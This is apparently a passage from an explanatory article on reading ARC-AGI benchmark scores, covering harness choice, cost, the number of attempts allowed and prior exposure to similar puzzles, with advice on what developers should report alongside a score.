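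People come to the games with years of experience of objects, goals and other games. A critic could still say that a model's training data must have contained something similar enough to the games, but if any useful experience counts as memorisation, the same objection applies to people.

The foundation could run such a trial with ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says it hopes to launch in early 2027. The new version will focus on tasks that require new ideas. First-day scores will be the most informative, because developers can start practising after that. If scores started low and later rose, the rise would be harder to interpret, because it could come from practice or from newer models being better at learning in general. Testing those models on another unfamiliar format would help to distinguish the two.

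### What to report with a score

The harness can change which model comes first. With the Standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 percentage points. In ARC Prize's results table, which lists each model's higher score, GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 100% to Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7%. The Standard harness treats models more equally, while the adapter is closer to how customers use them. Anyone who reports only one of these scores should say which harness produced it and whether the games were public, semi-private or private.

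Cost matters because a system can sometimes make up for a poor method by trying a great many possibilities. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that scored 13.33% on the public puzzles of the second version, at $0.000035 per puzzle. They consider this comparable to the top three private scores of 2025, but the comparison is loose because the puzzles were different. A higher score doesn't always cost more. With the Standard harness, running GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games cost about $48,000 at medium effort but $26,000 at maximum effort, because it needed fewer moves.

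The number of attempts allowed can also change a score a lot. Chollet's original rules allowed three tries at each answer. A system with a 50% chance of success on each independent try would get 87.5% of the puzzles right in three. In the games, the action count includes any extra tries during a first playthrough. But a system that plays the same game again and remembers the first time has an advantage that the human testers didn't have.

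Prior exposure to similar puzzles is the hardest thing to report, but it can change what a score means. Chollet told Patel that Jack Cole's model, which had reached 35% on the first version, had trained on millions of generated puzzles. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch on only the thousand or so available puzzles, with the test answers hidden, and scored 44% on the public evaluation set. Another system, CompressARC, learned only from the puzzle it was solving and scored between about 20% and 34%, according to ARC Prize. The scores come from different sets, so they aren't strictly comparable, but practice on millions of similar puzzles can't explain the last two.

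Developers should therefore say how many similar puzzles or games a system trained on, and whether they finished training it before the test's format became public. The winning entries of the 2026 competition are open source, which makes it much easier to find out how their makers prepared them. For the top-scoring commercial models, outsiders have to rely on what the companies choose to disclose.
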